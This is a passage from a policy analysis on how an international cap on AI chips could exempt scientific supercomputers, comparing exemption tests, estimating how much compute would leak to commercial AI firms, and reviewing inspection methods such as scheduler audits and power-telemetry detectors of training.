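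By contrast, a maximum AI speed would keep private laboratories out, but it would also exclude Arrhenius, which uses chips of the same class as the H100. Supercomputer and AI chips are not diverging in every case. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the AMD chip planned for Discovery, Oak Ridge's next flagship, was expected to combine features of supercomputer processors with AI capabilities. Finland's LUMI-AI will use a chip from the same series.

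Chipmakers could make the test work by building a research accelerator with deliberately slow low-precision arithmetic. But climate scientists increasingly want to run AI weather models as well as simulations, and the chip would run the AI models poorly. The market might also be too small to cover the cost of a separate design.

Another option is to restrict the connections between groups of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) presents this as an especially promising way to prevent large training runs while allowing a finished model to answer text queries efficiently. This restriction would suit a research centre badly, because a climate model running on thousands of accelerators also needs fast connections.

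### Could it depend on the user or the purpose?

A user test would exempt the hours that universities and public research bodies use and count the hours that companies use. Arrhenius would be almost entirely exempt and IT4LIA partly exempt. At the gigafactory, the exemption would cover only public researchers' hours, a fraction of the about 9% that public authorities might afford at €2 per GPU-hour.

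These results are close to what a good exemption should produce, but it would misclassify some individual projects. Focused Energy's fusion research on EuroHPC machines would count as commercial because a company did it. A university's training run for a general-purpose language model would be exempt, even if the university released the model to every company in Europe.

Joint projects are harder still. The US Department of Energy (DOE) runs the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up research with AI. FedScoop's *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits* reports that companies outnumbered universities, national laboratories and non-profit organisations in the programme's first 278 team awards. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* reports that in July the DOE demonstrated the programme's computing platform, which will let partner laboratories and private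 businesses log in with their own credentials. An official could divide a team's hours by each partner's share of the work, but the partners would have to estimate those shares themselves.

A purpose test would treat Focused Energy correctly. Applicants already describe their projects to EuroHPC, and experts read the larger proposals. Its weakness is that work can be both scientific and commercial. Genesis teams typically keep ownership of their inventions while the government gets rights to use them, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*. One of the first projects on Lux will produce custom AI models for materials and advanced manufacturing, and a company could truthfully call that work both research and product development.

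Nearly everything at IT4LIA could qualify under a loose purpose test. At the gigafactory, so could any customer with a research department.

Governments could tighten the test by exempting a company's hours only until it put the resulting model on the market, which is also when the AI Act's research exemption ends. The hours would then count towards the cap retrospectively. If the start-up in Ljubljana used 50,000 GPU-hours and began selling its model, the AI factory would have to give up the equivalent of six accelerators for a year. A company that used its model internally and never sold it would still be exempt. Requiring open release would cover that case, but many companies would refuse the condition.

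### Could it depend on the size of each training run?

The last option would exempt any computer, whoever owns or uses it, as long as nobody used it for a training run above an agreed size. This comes closest to the purpose of a cap, since a small weather model poses little of the danger that a frontier model might. It would also leave conventional simulation unrestricted, including a carmaker's crash tests.

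All three machines could exceed 10^24 FLOP, the level at which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would ban training. At 40% utilisation, a single project using the whole machine would reach that level in 19 days on Arrhenius, about a day and a half on IT4LIA and about nine hours on the gigafactory. The exemption would therefore depend on the operator's behaviour, and officials could withdraw it only after the chips were in place.

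The biggest mistake would be to exempt commercial inference. A gigafactory could spend all its time running chatbots for paying customers and remain exempt, because running a finished model isn't training. Its customers would no longer need capped chips for that work, so other companies could use those chips for training. Governments could prevent this by counting commercial inference towards the cap. They would also need a way to approve large scientific runs, or the limit would prohibit projects such as the EUROPA consortium's open language model.

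| Test | Arrhenius | IT4LIA | Gigafactory | Worst mistake | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public ownership | Exempt | Exempt | Counted | Exempts company training at AI factories | Exempt only the share researchers use |
| Chip type (64-bit speed) | Exempt | Exempt | Depends on the chips | Exempts private laboratories with the same chips | Make a separate research chip |
| User | Almost all exempt | Split | Mostly counted | Counts scientific work by companies | Divide the hours of joint projects |
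| Declared purpose | Exempt | Mostly exempt | Depends on customers' declarations | Exempts research that becomes a product | Count the hours once the product is on sale |
| Size of training run | Exempt below the limit | Exempt below the limit | Exempt below the limit | Exempts commercial inference | Count inference for paying customers |

### How much computing would leak to companies?

Suppose governments let an AI factory buy 20,000 H100-equivalents outside the cap, and companies get 25% of its time. The companies could then use the equivalent of 5,000 accelerators full-time, or 43.8 million GPU-hours a year. If they used all of that time for training at 40% utilisation, they could do about 6×10^25 FLOP a year.

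Some of those companies would otherwise have rented the same hours from a cloud provider, so their own training doesn't increase. But as long as buyers want more chips than the cap allows, the cloud provider can rent the freed accelerators to someone else, and total commercial computing still goes up by 5,000 accelerators.

The effect could be larger than that. If the AI factory would have bought its 20,000 chips anyway, the exemption gives researchers nothing extra. The factory gets its chips from outside the cap, and the 20,000 it would have bought under the cap go to the next bidders, most of them probably AI companies. The table compares each situation with the outcome without an exemption.

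| Situation | Extra accelerators for research | Extra accelerators for companies |
|---|---|---|
| Chips are scarce and the AI factory would have got none | 15,000 | 5,000 |
| Chips are scarce but the AI factory would have bought 20,000 anyway | 0 | 20,000 |
| As in the first row, but private buyers' allowance falls by 5,000 | 15,000 | 0 |
| The cap is higher than demand | 0 | 0 |

AI companies would probably outbid EuroHPC under a cap, so the first row is likely closer to what would happen than the second. Public computing time would replace commercial time, rather than add to it, in two situations. One is the third row, where governments deduct the companies' share from what private buyers may have. The other is a cap too high to matter, because cloud providers that lose customers to a public machine would then order fewer chips.

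There is a reasonable case for ignoring the leak. Colossus 2, xAI's data centre, may have about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, so 5,000 H100-equivalents would be 0.3% of one private site. If companies had a quarter of EuroHPC's roughly 72,000 H100-equivalents, they would have about 18,000, or about 1% of Colossus 2. A strict inspection system might harm scientists more than a leak of that size would harm anyone else.

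But the leak is small mainly because EuroHPC is small. Other governments would expect the same exemption, and each could decide which of its own machines to call scientific. If the EU persuaded them to exempt the seven gigafactories too, the exemption would cover at least 600,000 more H100-equivalents once those sites reached full size, and commercial customers would use most of that capacity.

### What could the United States exempt?

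Lux shows how quickly the category could grow. It opened to scientists in mid-November 2026 with over 4,000 accelerators, and AMD is investing in it alongside the DOE. Half of its 3.5 million node-hours a year go to the Genesis Mission. OLCF reserves the other half for paid use by public and private partners. AMD will use part of that half for development and testing and offer some of it to its own partners.

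With eight accelerators per node, the paid half comes to 14 million GPU-hours a year, more than the EUROPA consortium's maximum award. The smallest purchase is 175,000 node-hours over six months, so the paid half has room for at most five customers at a time. TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* describes Lux as a national laboratory system that "doubles as a commercial AI cloud", with its chip supplier among the tenants.

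An exemption for national laboratories would cover all of Lux, whereas a user test would cover about half. TechRadar credits the shared funding with getting the machine built and opened in little more than a year, and without AMD's money researchers might have had to wait much longer. Under a cap with a laboratory exemption, though, AMD would have an unusual incentive to supply Lux, because those chips would not count towards its permitted production and AMD would get some of the computing time back.

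A much bigger machine, Solstice, is planned at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. It will have 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators, according to the US Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* (2025). If they perform like the GB200, that is about 250,000 H100-equivalents in 16-bit arithmetic, three and a half times the EuroHPC total. NVIDIA (2025) presented the machine as one for "public researchers". If companies still got half of it, as on Lux, they would have 125,000 H100-equivalents, about seven times what they could get from EuroHPC.

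Companies also provide computing time to the government. Under the Argonne partnership, Oracle agreed to give the DOE immediate access to AI computing while the new systems were being built, according to World Wide Technology's *Argonne expands nation's AI infrastructure with powerful new supercomputers and public-private partnerships*. FedScoop reported that eleven companies have promised the Genesis Mission's consortium $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits, including $1 billion from Nvidia and $200 million from OpenAI. An ownership test would not cover any research done on the companies' machines. Under a purpose test, the companies could ask for exempt chips to replace the capacity they had given away.

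There is no cap today, so none of these arrangements is an attempt to evade one. But under a cap, governments that wanted more exempt capacity could openly sign more contracts of a kind they already use, and every other signatory would then have a reason to do the same. DOE officials were hoping for "many" similar partnerships when the Oak Ridge machines were announced, SiliconANGLE noted, citing Reuters.

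### What could an inspector check?

The best place for an inspector to start is the job scheduler's records, which normally show which project used which nodes and for how long. The inspector could use them to work out how much time went to companies and to look for unusually large jobs.

Many centres also record how their hardware behaves. Oak Ridge staff analysed a year of data from Summit, an earlier supercomputer, covering more than 100 measurements per node every second and over 840,000 jobs, according to *Literature Study on Operational Data Analytics Frameworks in Large-scale Computing Infrastructures* (2026). Computing centres had reasons to identify workloads long before anyone proposed using the data to enforce a treaty. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022) promoted workload identification as a way to schedule jobs better and waste less computing time.

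*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes how inspectors could use such records for "compute accounting". An operator declares the work its chips have done, and inspectors check the declaration. If the declared work accounts for nearly all the available chip hours, too few remain for a prohibited training run.

This works better on small machines. At 40% utilisation, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 694,000 H100-hours. The table shows what share of each machine's annual capacity that is.

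| Machine | H100-equivalent hours a year | Share needed for 10^24 FLOP | Share needed for 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrhenius | 13 million | 5% | 53% |
| IT4LIA | 175 million | 0.4% | 4% |
| Medium-sized gigafactory | 657 million | 0.1% | 1% |

An inspector who could account for 97% of Arrhenius's hours would know that nobody had used the remaining 3% to train a model with 10^24 FLOP. To rule out the same training run at a gigafactory, the inspector would have to account for more than 99.9% of the hours. Ordinary faults and maintenance take up far more than 0.1% of the hours, so the inspector would need reliable records of those too.

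The register could also be false. Inspectors could check it by rerunning parts of the declared work in a data centre that all sides trust. Rerunning 1% of IT4LIA's work would keep 200 accelerators busy all year, and the inspectors would need copies of researchers' programs and data.

Existing European audits would help with only part of this, because they cover only Union access time, which is at most half of the time on a EuroHPC machine and could be less than a tenth on a gigafactory. They would be good evidence of how EuroHPC had divided its own hours, but the inspector would also need records for the states' share and for the consortium's commercial customers. An annual audit would also come too late to stop a training run that lasts a day and a half, so it would be more suitable for correcting the next year's supply of chips.

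The gigafactories' user screening could also record which customers are universities, public bodies or companies, but it would show little about what they were computing.

Inspectors could check the building too. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests adapting a practice of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors compare nuclear sites with their declared designs. A similar check could confirm that a data centre had no hidden rooms for undeclared chips. The gigafactories don't exist yet, so inspectors could start during construction. A gigafactory may be spread over several sites in different countries, and the inspectors would need access to all of them.

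### Can measurements tell AI training from simulation?

It is often possible, at least in tests, to recognise AI training without looking at the program itself. During training, a chip runs data through the model, works backwards to find how each parameter should change and then updates the parameters. It repeats this cycle many thousands of times, which produces a characteristic pattern of power use. Four studies published in 2026 tried to recognise training from that pattern or from related signals.

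In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine readings that Nvidia's chips already provide once a second, including power, temperature, memory use and traffic between the chip and the rest of its computer. Their software was 98.2% accurate at distinguishing training from all other work, which included 65 runs of scientific computing, such as simulations of bodies moving under gravity.

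Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of a single accelerator. They could distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy from five-second recordings, even for AI models that were new to their software. The parameter update was the clearest sign of training.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) took the opposite approach, recording only the permitted work and treating anything that looked different as suspicious. In the test, the system detected all 188 periods of undeclared training and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

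Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, asked whether a single power meter for a whole building would be enough to detect AI training. Chips that train a model together alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, so their combined power use rises and falls with that cycle. The method detected at least 96% of training runs when nobody tried to hide them, but the data came from a simulation.

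| Study | Measurement | Tested on | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Built-in chip readings | Nine types of GPU | 3.06% of non-training work |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current to one chip | One H200 | Included in the 3% total error |
| Kimpson | Current to one chip, compared with permitted work | One H200 | One in 8.8 hours |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Power use of a whole facility | Simulated data | 1% of five-minute periods |

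These error rates would be troublesome at a busy research centre. If 3.06% of Summit's 840,000 jobs had triggered a false alarm, staff would have had about 25,700 to investigate, or 70 a day. The true number could be higher or lower, because fewer than 5% of Rahman and Tajdari's test runs were scientific computing. An inspector could reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence, but would then miss more AI training.

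Kimpson's method would be harder to use at a research centre because it needs a complete set of recordings of permitted work. When he left out recordings of an idle chip, the system was in alarm for 99.97% of the idle time. A data centre that runs a few AI models all year could supply a complete set, but Arrhenius will run many research groups' own programs, and new ones will keep arriving. Even with complete recordings, one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean about 170 an hour across Arrhenius's 1,528 accelerators. That rate is very uncertain because it is based on a single alarm.

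The building-wide meter could flag simulations as AI training. Kimpson and colleagues point out that it detects a regular rhythm, not training itself, so a non-AI program with a similar cycle would set it off. Many simulations, like training, alternate between calculating and exchanging results. A climate model that took about a second per step could look much like a language model in training.

A more basic difficulty is that training is allowed on all three machines. A detector can show that a job is probably training, but a doctoral student's weather model and a company's chatbot can look alike to it. Kimpson and colleagues also exclude the question of how large a detected run is, which a size limit would depend on. Inspectors would have to combine the detector with scheduler records to estimate the run's size, and rely on project documents to learn its purpose.

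The detectors would be most useful on a machine whose operator had agreed to run only simulations, because any sign of training would then be worth investigating. A centre could set aside part of Arrhenius on those terms and get lighter checks for it, but the scientists using that part could not use AI methods there.

### Who would see the data?

Rahman and Tajdari's readings don't reveal a user's program, data or model, but they are useful as evidence only if the operator can't alter them, which would require security features in the chips. An external probe avoids this problem because it belongs to the inspector, but Gargiulo and Kulp expect it to need physical access and probably a continuous presence on site. They also note that other researchers have recovered the design and weights of neural networks from similar physical measurements. A company might reasonably object to a foreign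 inspector's probe on the chips that train its main product.

European rules would restrict foreign inspectors in any case. In the gigafactory tender, EuroHPC JU counts telemetry and metadata as core data, which must stay in the EU, and requires protection against access by ineligible third countries. An American or Chinese inspector could hardly take the scheduler records out of the EU. The EU would have to change the contracts or agree on a system in which European inspectors took the measurements and passed on only the conclusions.

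Researchers would have less to hide than companies but fewer people to handle the paperwork. A large AI company can employ a compliance department, while a physics group of five would have to explain its own software to an inspector. A mistaken order to stop a job could delay the group's work by months, because its next chance to apply for a large allocation might be half a year away. It would be fairer to let a job continue while an inspector asked about it, unless it was large enough to approach the training limit. Small jobs could be exempt from the checks, since a full Fast Lane grant on H100s provides only 7% of 10^24 FLOP.

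### Would a reserved quota work better?

Governments could keep one cap for everyone and reserve part of it for research instead of exempting science. If they set aside, for example, 100,000 H100-equivalents a year worldwide, scientists would have chips that AI companies couldn't outbid them for, and the total number of chips would stay the same.

The main advantage of a quota is that governments would have a reason to watch one another. A country that relabels a commercial data centre as scientific gets extra chips. Under an exemption, no other country's laboratories lose any, but under a quota those chips come out of the amount available to everyone else's scientists. Other countries would object and ask to see the usage records.

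A quota would still need a definition of science, but mistakes in applying it would do less damage. If officials wrongly accepted a machine with 5,000 accelerators as scientific, research would lose that many accelerators, but the total number of AI chips in the world would not increase.

AI factories could draw on both parts of the cap. In the earlier example, 15,000 of the 20,000 accelerators would come from the research quota and 5,000 from the commercial allowance. An annual audit would correct the split. If companies used 40% of the time instead of 25%, another 3,000 accelerators would count against the commercial allowance, and officials could deduct them from the factory's next order. Arrhenius could take nearly all its chips from the quota. The gigafactory would buy all its chips commercially, and governments could credit it for the hours that public researchers used. The size limit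 on training runs could apply to every machine that received research chips, to prevent laboratories from using them to build a frontier model.

Even with a reserved place in the queue, a laboratory might be unable to afford the chips, because scarcity could push up their price. The agreement would therefore need to set a price for research chips, perhaps the maker's usual price before the cap. It would also need to ban resale, because a laboratory with cheap chips and a tight budget would be tempted to sell them to an AI company.

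The size of the quota would be the hardest thing to negotiate. If a new method in biology or climate science needed more computing, an exemption would grow automatically, but a quota would stay fixed until governments renegotiated it. Countries would also disagree about how to divide it. EuroHPC would need 14,400 of the 100,000 chips in the annual quota to replace a fifth of its stock each year. The DOE's Solstice alone would need the whole world's quota for two and a half years. The DOE would have to persuade other countries' scientists that Solstice deserved that share, or buy some of the chips from the commercial allowance.
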